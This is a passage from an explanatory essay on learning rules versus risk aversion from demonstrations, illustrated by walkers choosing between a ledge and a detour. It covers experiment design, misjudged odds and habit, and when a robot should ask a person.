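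The method marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless cells because neither type of traveller had gone there. Shah and colleagues warn that too low a threshold will make the method treat places that people merely dislike as forbidden.

On a 5-by-5 grid, its average squared error in locating constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for the 2021 neural network method. But separating the groups seems to have contributed little to the lower error. Across 50 sets of demonstrations, a version that treated everyone as having the same preferences had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.023 for the version with two groups, and results varied between sets by much more than this difference.

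The study supports the general idea that people who want different things can share a rule, but it doesn't show that comparing people can separate rules from caution. The travellers differ in the terrain they like, and every move on the grid has a deterministic result, so differences in their attitudes to risk would have had no effect. The method also can't represent a limit such as at most a 1% chance of a fall. An experiment to test whether comparing people separates rules from caution would need slippery ground and demonstrators with known and different levels of caution, only some of them under a ban.

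Shah and colleagues suggest cancer treatment as an application. Patients share limits on toxicity and eligibility, but some accept severe side effects for a longer life and others don't. Treatment outcomes are uncertain, so attitudes to risk would also matter. If every patient declines a treatment, guidelines might rule it out, or the patients might find it too risky.

### Walkers who misjudge the odds or act from habit

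A test shows how the walker responds to the conditions they believe they face. Suppose a risk-neutral walker assigns a penalty of 40 to a fall but believes the chance of a slip is 15%, when it is really 5%. This walker takes the ledge in the handrail, flood and lucky-slip tests. In the drier-ledge test, the choice depends on how the walker's estimate of the chance of a slip changes. If the estimate falls in proportion, to 9%, the ledge scores 5.6, and the walker makes the same four choices as someone who dreads a fall. If it stays at 15%, the four choices match those of someone who uses CVaR.

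Another column in the table would settle this only if it changed what the walker believes. The engineer could let the walker watch a few hundred other crossings, or ask what they think the odds are. A walker who had only misjudged the odds would then take the ledge on the original slope, since 4 is less than 6, while the CVaR walker and the one who dreads a fall would stay on the detour. In Rawat and Rust's terms, the engineer has fixed the walker's beliefs so that their choices can reveal their preferences.

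Doubt about the handrail is a more serious problem, because it can make a cautious walker look obedient. If the walker still sees a chance $q$ of slipping, the CVaR over the worst tenth is $2+400q$, which is above 6 when $q$ is above 1%. So a cautious walker who is 98% sure that the handrail works, and expects to fall if it doesn't, will still take the detour, and the test will wrongly favour the ban by 56 to 1. The walker should be able to inspect the handrail and lean on it before the test begins.

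Habit has the same effect. Someone who has taken the detour every morning for a year may not notice the handrail. As a control test, the engineer can open a second detour that costs 2, with no danger and no sign. It offers the same saving of 4 as the ledge with the handrail, so an obedient walker and a cautious one should both switch to it. If the walker keeps to the usual detour, their failure to switch to the ledge is no evidence of a ban. Closing the usual detour for a day also interrupts a habit. With no other route, an obedient walker turns back, while a cautious one weighs the ledge against the cost of not getting across.

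The figure of 3,100 to 1 after two detours assumes that the walker made a new decision each time. If the walker just repeated the first detour without deciding again, the evidence is still 56 to 1.

Some rules also depend on the danger. A sign might close the ledge "when wet", or a neighbour might have fenced it off only because people kept falling. Adding a handrail could then remove the ban along with the risk, and a walker who had been obeying a real rule would cross. The crossing would show that the rule doesn't apply to a ledge with a handrail, but not that there was no rule before, so a robot should not take it as permission to use the ledge without a handrail. The flood is a better test for such a ban because it leaves the ledge unchanged.

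### When nobody can run a test

Sometimes the demonstrator has left, the change would be dangerous or expensive, or the conditions have never varied. Rawat and Rust describe such a case in economics. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has changed too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore fitted a model of how people buy and trade cars and used it to simulate other tax rates. Such predictions depend on the model being right. In the slope example, two models fit equally well and make opposite predictions, so simulating one of them would only repeat the assumption that it is the right one.

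The learner can keep both explanations and check whether they lead to different choices in the current situation. Often they don't, so a robot needs to flag the question only when it reaches a place where they do, such as a ledge with a handrail.

At that point it is simplest to ask someone. The wording matters because people use the same words for rules and dangers. "You can't go that way" may mean that the neighbour objects or that the path is slippery. A better question is "Would you use the ledge if it had a handrail?", because it is about whether making the route safer would change the person's choice, although people don't always do what they say they would.

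The cost of the two possible mistakes gives a limit on how much trouble a question is worth. In terms of the earlier probability $p$, harm $K$ and waste $w$, a robot that has to act without an answer can choose the less costly error, with an expected loss of

$$\min\{pK,\ (1-p)\,w\}.$$

A reliable answer removes this loss, so asking is worthwhile if the burden of asking is smaller than the loss. With $K=100$ and even odds of a ban, the expected loss is 2 units per crossing with the handrail and 20.5 in the flood. Interrupting a busy person is hardly worth it for a single crossing with the handrail, but for a robot that will make a hundred such crossings, the answer is worth up to 200 units.

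If nobody can estimate how likely the ban is, the robot can compare the worst outcome of each choice. It then stays off the ledge whenever $K$ is larger than $w$. This rule is cruder because it gives an unlikely ban the same weight as a likely one.

Staying off the ledge has another disadvantage that the formula leaves out. The robot's own detours provide no evidence about the ban, so it can keep avoiding the ledge for years after the reason for caution has gone. The designer can limit this by setting a date to ask again and by having the robot keep watching other people. Once the handrail is up, one crossing by someone the ban would apply to is strong evidence that the ledge is open.
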